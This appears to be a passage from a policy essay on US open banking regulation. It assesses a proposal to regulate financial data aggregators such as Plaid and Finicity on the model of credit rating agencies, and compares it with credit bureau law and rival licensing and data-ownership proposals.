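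By early August 2026 the CFPB had sent a proposal to the White House for review, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026), but the text was not yet public. Such reviews ordinarily take no more than 90 days, so this one would have been due to end around early November. Even a proposal published then would need a public comment period before it could become final. So in December 2026 the 2024 rule is almost certainly still on the books, with the CFPB unable to enforce it.

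Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026) notes that the injunction binds only the CFPB, so state attorneys general might argue that they can enforce the rule themselves. New York legislators introduced bills in March 2026 that would create a similar right under state law, ban fees, and cover all consumer financial products as well as small business accounts. The bills come closer than the federal rule to the breadth Packin admired in Australia. They were still in committee in June, however, and a state ban on bank fees could conflict with federal banking law.

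Contracts have meanwhile given some customers a way to share their data. American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* (2026) describes a March agreement under which Truist, a large bank, will let its customers connect to Plaid without handing over their passwords. Other banks have waited to see what the CFPB requires, so a customer's ability to move her data still depends largely on where she banks.

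Consumer Finance Monitor suggests that the new federal rule will relax the ban on fees but keep most of the other duties. If so, the CFPB will have to defend its power to require data sharing with third parties, after telling the Kentucky court that it had no such power. Berry (2026) reports in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* that experts expect another lawsuit in any case. Whether banks or FinTech companies bring it will depend on the details of the fees.

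## Regulating data aggregators like credit rating agencies

*Show Me the (Data About the) Money!* also suggests regulating aggregators, the companies that carry the data, as gatekeepers, "in ways analogous to credit rating agencies". Gatekeepers here are intermediaries that others have to rely on for access or trustworthy information, so they are a convenient place to put legal duties. Regulators could watch the few aggregators that most budgeting apps use, whereas they would struggle to watch every app. The case for these rules doesn't depend on how the courts read Section 1033, which covers what banks must hand over.

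The rules for aggregators would have to deal with competition, informed consent and data security. Packin's abstract does not list the rating-agency rules she would borrow, so a fair test of her proposal has to consider each of the main ones.

### How US law regulates rating agencies

A rating agency such as Standard & Poor's grades debt from AAA, the safest, down to D. These grades matter partly because, for decades, financial rules required or encouraged banks, insurers, pension funds and others to hold highly rated debt. A company that wanted to sell them bonds therefore needed a good rating. The company selling the bonds usually pays for the rating, which gives the agency a reason to grade generously.

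That conflict of interest did serious damage before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities that later failed. Examiners from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, found a 2006 email in which a manager at one agency hoped that he and his colleagues would be "wealthy and retired" before the "house of cards" fell.

Congress set up a registration system for credit rating agencies in 2006 and strengthened it through Dodd-Frank in 2010. An agency that wants official recognition registers with the SEC. It must publish its methods and the record of its past ratings, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, avoid some conflicts entirely, and have policies to prevent misuse of confidential information. The SEC's Office of Credit Ratings examines every registered agency each year. Dodd-Frank also made it easier for investors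 to sue an agency that knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the facts behind a rating.

The regulation of credit rating agencies has had discouraging results for anyone who hopes to copy it. Partnoy (2017) concluded that the agencies' methods remained unreliable and urged regulators to carry out the oversight Congress had ordered. Bradshaw (2021) found that the agencies still held a "powerful quasi-governmental position" and recommended civil and criminal cases against them if oversight stayed ineffective. Reason Foundation's *Unfinished Business* proposes abolishing registration, arguing that analysts would do better work if they competed freely.

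In July 2010, Dodd-Frank exposed credit rating agencies to liability as experts when bond sellers quoted their ratings in offering documents. The agencies then refused to let sellers quote them. SEC rules required some bond sellers to disclose ratings, so part of the market stalled until the SEC's staff agreed not to enforce the disclosure rule. A dominant data aggregator could put similar pressure on its regulator, since millions of people would notice if their apps stopped working.

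### Which duties fit an aggregator

Of the rules for credit rating agencies, regular examination fits data aggregators best. The FDIC's inspector general had worried that bank examiners might never inspect a FinTech company. An examiner could check whether an aggregator stores passwords safely and deletes data when a customer leaves, which customers cannot check themselves.

Registration could also work, but only if it is compulsory or benefits the firms that register. Rating agencies register because other rules give recognised ratings a special status. The obvious benefit for aggregators would be a right to connect to banks, like the one PSD2 gives authorised providers. The danger is that Plaid can afford to register more easily than a start-up can. Congress passed the 2006 law partly to increase competition among rating agencies, yet the three largest still account for more than 90 percent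 of outstanding ratings.

Credit rating agencies and data aggregators have similar conflicts of interest. Investors rely on a rating that the bond seller bought, and customers rely on an aggregator that the app company pays. Carrillo's *Platform Money* (2024) describes how Plaid also sells identity checks to banks and credit scoring services to lenders. Plaid therefore earns more as it finds more uses for the data, while many customers would presumably prefer fewer.

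The detailed conflict-of-interest rules for rating agencies suit data aggregators less well. For example, an agency may not rate a client that supplies 10 percent or more of its revenue, because it might inflate the rating to keep the client. This risk doesn't arise for an aggregator that only moves data, since it issues no ratings. A more useful rule would separate the staff who move the data from the staff who sell analysis of it, much as agencies must keep their sales staff away from ratings.

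Disclosure might work better for aggregators than it does for rating agencies. It can take years to learn whether a rating was sound, but anyone with access to an aggregator's copy of an account and the bank's record can compare them the same day. Published error rates would help banks and app companies choose an aggregator, but would do little for customers, who don't make that choice.

The analogy with rating agencies is weakest on what the regulator may control. A rating is an opinion about whether a borrower will repay, and agencies have often argued in court that their ratings are protected speech. Congress has barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. An aggregator that reports a balance of $1,500 is making a factual claim. Copying the rating-agency model whole would needlessly keep a regulator from deciding how the aggregator must encrypt that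 figure or how long it may keep it.

The distinction is less clear when an aggregator sells judgments along with data. If it decides which deposits count as wages, or scores a borrower, its work is closer to that of a credit rating agency. But it is rating a person, and the United States has had a law on consumer reports, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, since 1970.

### Treating aggregators as credit bureaus

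The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers companies, most notably credit bureaus, that assemble or evaluate information about consumers and supply it for decisions about credit, insurance or jobs. These companies must follow reasonable procedures to keep their reports accurate and may release a report only for purposes the Act permits. In 2001, the OCC warned that aggregators might fall under the same rules.

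The Act would help the borrower in the earlier hypothetical if the aggregator had made a mistake. Suppose Bank A gives the aggregator access, but the aggregator's software misses her $2,500 deposit there, and the online lender rejects her. The lender would have to tell her which company supplied the report. She could then see her file and dispute the error, and the company would generally have 30 days to investigate. Rating-agency law gives her no comparable rights. A dispute would help much less if Bank A had blocked the aggregator, because the aggregator could not obtain the missing figure.

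At least one aggregator, Finicity (2021), has argued in a white paper that the Act should apply to aggregators in certain circumstances, as more lenders, insurers and employers use account data. Finicity may have expected the rules to burden its competitors more than itself, but its argument is sound either way. Plaid has since set up a subsidiary, Plaid Check, that operates as a consumer reporting agency. So the Act can cover account data used in lending without treating all aggregation as credit reporting.

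The Act leaves a lot out, however. A budgeting app doesn't decide whether anyone gets a loan, so the data it receives will usually fall outside the Act. An aggregator may also argue that it only passes information along and does not "assemble" it.

The Act also does little for security. Carrillo considers American financial data law, including this Act, too old and weak to govern even traditional companies. Equifax, a credit bureau the Act clearly covers, leaked the names and dates of birth of about 147 million people in 2017. The settlement required it to pay $300 million in compensation, or about $2 a person.

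### What customers agreed to

Rating-agency law doesn't help with consent, because its rules don't cover what an aggregator should show a customer before she enters her bank password. Companies usually hire the agencies that rate them, though an agency may also rate a company that never asked.

A lawsuit against Finicity illustrates the problem. The plaintiff alleged that Finicity used counterfeit trademarks to impersonate banks, so customers gave it their passwords thinking it was their bank. Finicity then allegedly collected their data, repackaged it and sold it to FinTech companies. The claims included violations of federal racketeering law, a Utah consumer protection law and California's law against phishing (using fake messages or websites to obtain personal information).

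These were allegations, and Finicity asked the court to send the dispute to private arbitration. A ruling on that request decides who will hear the case, not whether the log-in pages deceived anyone. The request also raised the consent problem again, because a company seeking arbitration has to show that the customer agreed to it. A customer who thought she was on her bank's website might not have realized that she was accepting an aggregator's terms.

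Plaid settled a consumer class action with similar allegations for $58 million in 2022. It agreed to delete some data and make its role clearer to customers. Plaid denied wrongdoing, and the case ended without a finding that it had misled anyone. The size of the settlement suggests that Plaid took the risk of losing seriously, but companies also settle to avoid the cost of a trial.

Clearer log-in pages would make deception less likely, but customers would still have little choice, because anyone who wants a particular app generally has to accept whichever aggregator it uses.

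### Visa's failed purchase and Mastercard's successful one

Visa announced in January 2020 that it would buy Plaid for $5.3 billion. Zuluaga (2020), in *Visa’s Plaid Buy May Move Needle on Bank-Fintech Data Fight*, thought the deal could be a "game changer" in the dispute over account data. Mastercard announced its purchase of Finicity later that year. Fintech Nexus, summarising an American Banker article, warned that the two deals would make the card networks "gatekeepers and tollkeepers" for open banking. That warning was about companies controlling access for their own profit, whereas Packin wants aggregators to be gatekeepers that owe duties to the people who depend on them.

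The Department of Justice sued in November 2020 to stop Visa from buying Plaid. It alleged that Plaid was developing a way to pay merchants straight from a bank account, which would compete with Visa's debit cards, and that Visa wanted to remove the threat early. According to the complaint, Visa's chief executive described the purchase as an "insurance policy". Awrey and Macey's *The Promise & Perils of Open Finance* (2023) quotes other passages, including one in which Visa executives call Plaid "the best of breed".

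Visa abandoned the deal in January 2021, so no court ruled on the allegations. The executives' words are good evidence that Visa saw Plaid as a threat, but weaker evidence that Plaid would have become a major payments company. Investors valued Plaid at more than $13 billion a few months later, but they were paying high prices for many FinTech companies at the time.

Mastercard completed its purchase of Finicity for about $1 billion two weeks after the government sued Visa. Competition authorities seldom explain why they let a merger through. They probably allowed this one because Mastercard was much smaller than Visa in debit cards and Finicity was better known for helping lenders check borrowers' finances than for payments.

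Packin was right that the card companies' interest in aggregators deserved attention. But the two deals show that the rating-agency model would add little. Disclosure rules would have revealed Mastercard's ownership of Finicity, but that was already public knowledge. Conflict rules might stop Finicity from favouring Mastercard's products, but wouldn't stop an aggregator from becoming too powerful.

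The credit rating agency model might be more useful if an aggregator ran a price comparison site and steered customers toward its best-paying clients. Patterson (2012) argued in *Manipulation of Product Ratings* that competition law had paid little attention to companies that manipulate the ratings they sell, and that one of Dodd-Frank's requirements for rating agencies could help.

### How later scholars used the article

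Awrey and Macey call Packin's article "the most sustained and informative treatment" of aggregators' role in the United States. They cite it on several points, including the cost of APIs for small banks, the uncertainty over Section 1033, and the risk that companies will use account data to discriminate or exploit customers' biases. They also credit her with anticipating many of the basic duties in their licensing plan, citing 23 of her article's 72 pages.

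Awrey and Macey are less generous about the field as a whole. Citing Packin among others, they describe the problems of consent and security as "already well understood", and then say that both supporters and critics of open finance have ignored the economics of aggregation. This is only partly fair to Packin, who gave competition as one of her reasons to regulate. But her abstract focuses on who might own an aggregator, while Awrey and Macey explain why one could become a monopoly even if nobody bought it.

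In their explanation, an aggregator spends heavily to connect to thousands of banks but very little to serve each additional app. The United States has 9,907 insured deposit-taking institutions by their count, compared with 81 in Canada, so American app companies have a strong reason to hire an aggregator that has already made the connections. Apps want the aggregator that reaches the most banks, and banks want the one that reaches the most apps. Software developers also prefer to learn the most popular API. All of these factors help the largest aggregator grow.

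The theory is plausible, but one of Awrey and Macey's comparisons overstates Plaid's lead. They compare the 11,000 or more institutions from which Plaid could obtain data with figures of 1,400 to 1,800 for three competitors, but the competitors' figures count clients, not data sources. By its own count, Yodlee had more than 11,000 data sources in 2015. Plaid's thousands of app clients are better evidence of its strength. Awrey and Macey also feared that aggregators would replace banks at the top of the financial system, which looks less likely now that JPMorgan has made Plaid pay for data.

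Carrillo, by contrast, says Packin supports a consumer's right to manage financial data, along with CFPB regulation of aggregators based on transparency, informed consent and competition. He adds that the CFPB included many of these principles in its 2023 proposal for the open banking rule.

The CFPB did not necessarily get these ideas from Packin, since by 2022 they were common concerns among people who followed the industry. The agency's non-binding principles of 2017 already covered informed consent, security and disputes, and its symposium report (CFPB, 2020) discussed the same subjects. Consumer Reports (2021) asked for secure consent and a right to correct data. Alcazar and Hayashi (2022) raised concerns about security, privacy and competition in *Data Aggregators*.

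The comparison to rating agencies is the most original part of Packin's proposal, but it seems to have attracted the least interest. Carrillo's summary omits it, and Awrey and Macey model their licence on open banking systems abroad.

### Rival proposals

Awrey and Macey propose four measures. Aggregators would need a licence that requires them to obtain informed consent, meet security standards and report to the regulator. The government would promote a standard API and could require banks, aggregators and FinTech companies to share data with one another. Each aggregator would have to serve all regulated financial companies and rival aggregators at published prices. Finally, no aggregator could own a financial company or be owned by one.

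The third part resembles the rules that opened railways, telephone networks and power lines to competitors. Such rules suit aggregators, which carry data, better than rating-agency rules do. The fourth part, the most drastic, would probably force Mastercard to sell Finicity and the banks to give up their stakes in Akoya. Plaid might also have to stop selling some services to lenders, depending on how the law distinguished analysing data from providing finance. These are severe measures for preventing abuses that Awrey and Macey mostly predict rather than document, although they are right that breaking up a monopoly later would be harder.

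They would let the CFPB issue the licences, since it has a mandate to promote competition. Carrillo replies that it has no "overarching" mandate of that kind. Dodd-Frank lists competitive markets among the agency's purposes but does not make it a general antitrust enforcer. Separating aggregation from finance would require an act of Congress in any case.

Fracassi and Magnuson (2021), in *Data Autonomy*, rely more on customer choice. They argue that privacy reforms often stop data sharing entirely, which protects large banks from competition. They would give people ownership of their data and require institutions to share it safely, in a standard format, with whomever the customer chooses. Customers could still sign away their ownership rights by clicking "I agree", so most of the proposal's benefit would come from the duty to share. Rigby and Sharma (2024), in *Open Banking*, doubt that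 such mandates alone can fix the problems dominant platforms cause.

Carrillo's own proposal relies much less on consent. It covers transfers between bank accounts and digital wallets such as Venmo. An aggregator could collect, use and keep only the data "strictly necessary" to move the money and obey other laws, which is a tighter standard than "reasonably necessary" in the 2024 rule. Plaid can obtain a customer's whole transaction history, including where she made each purchase, and very little of that is needed to send a friend $20. The customer would have this protection even if she had never heard of Plaid. The main drawback is that an aggregator might lose data that helps it detect fraud, unless the law required those checks. Carrillo accepts that his rule would have some bad effects on other open banking services.

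*Consumer Agents* (2026) instead compares digital helpers to labour unions and stockbrokers, which American laws of the 1930s strengthened to help workers and investors. Those laws did nothing similar for consumers, and some newer laws try to fill that gap by requiring dominant companies to give data to digital helpers. A stockbroker is a better model than a rating agency for a budgeting app, because the broker and the app both act for a customer who chose them. It is not a better model for an aggregator.
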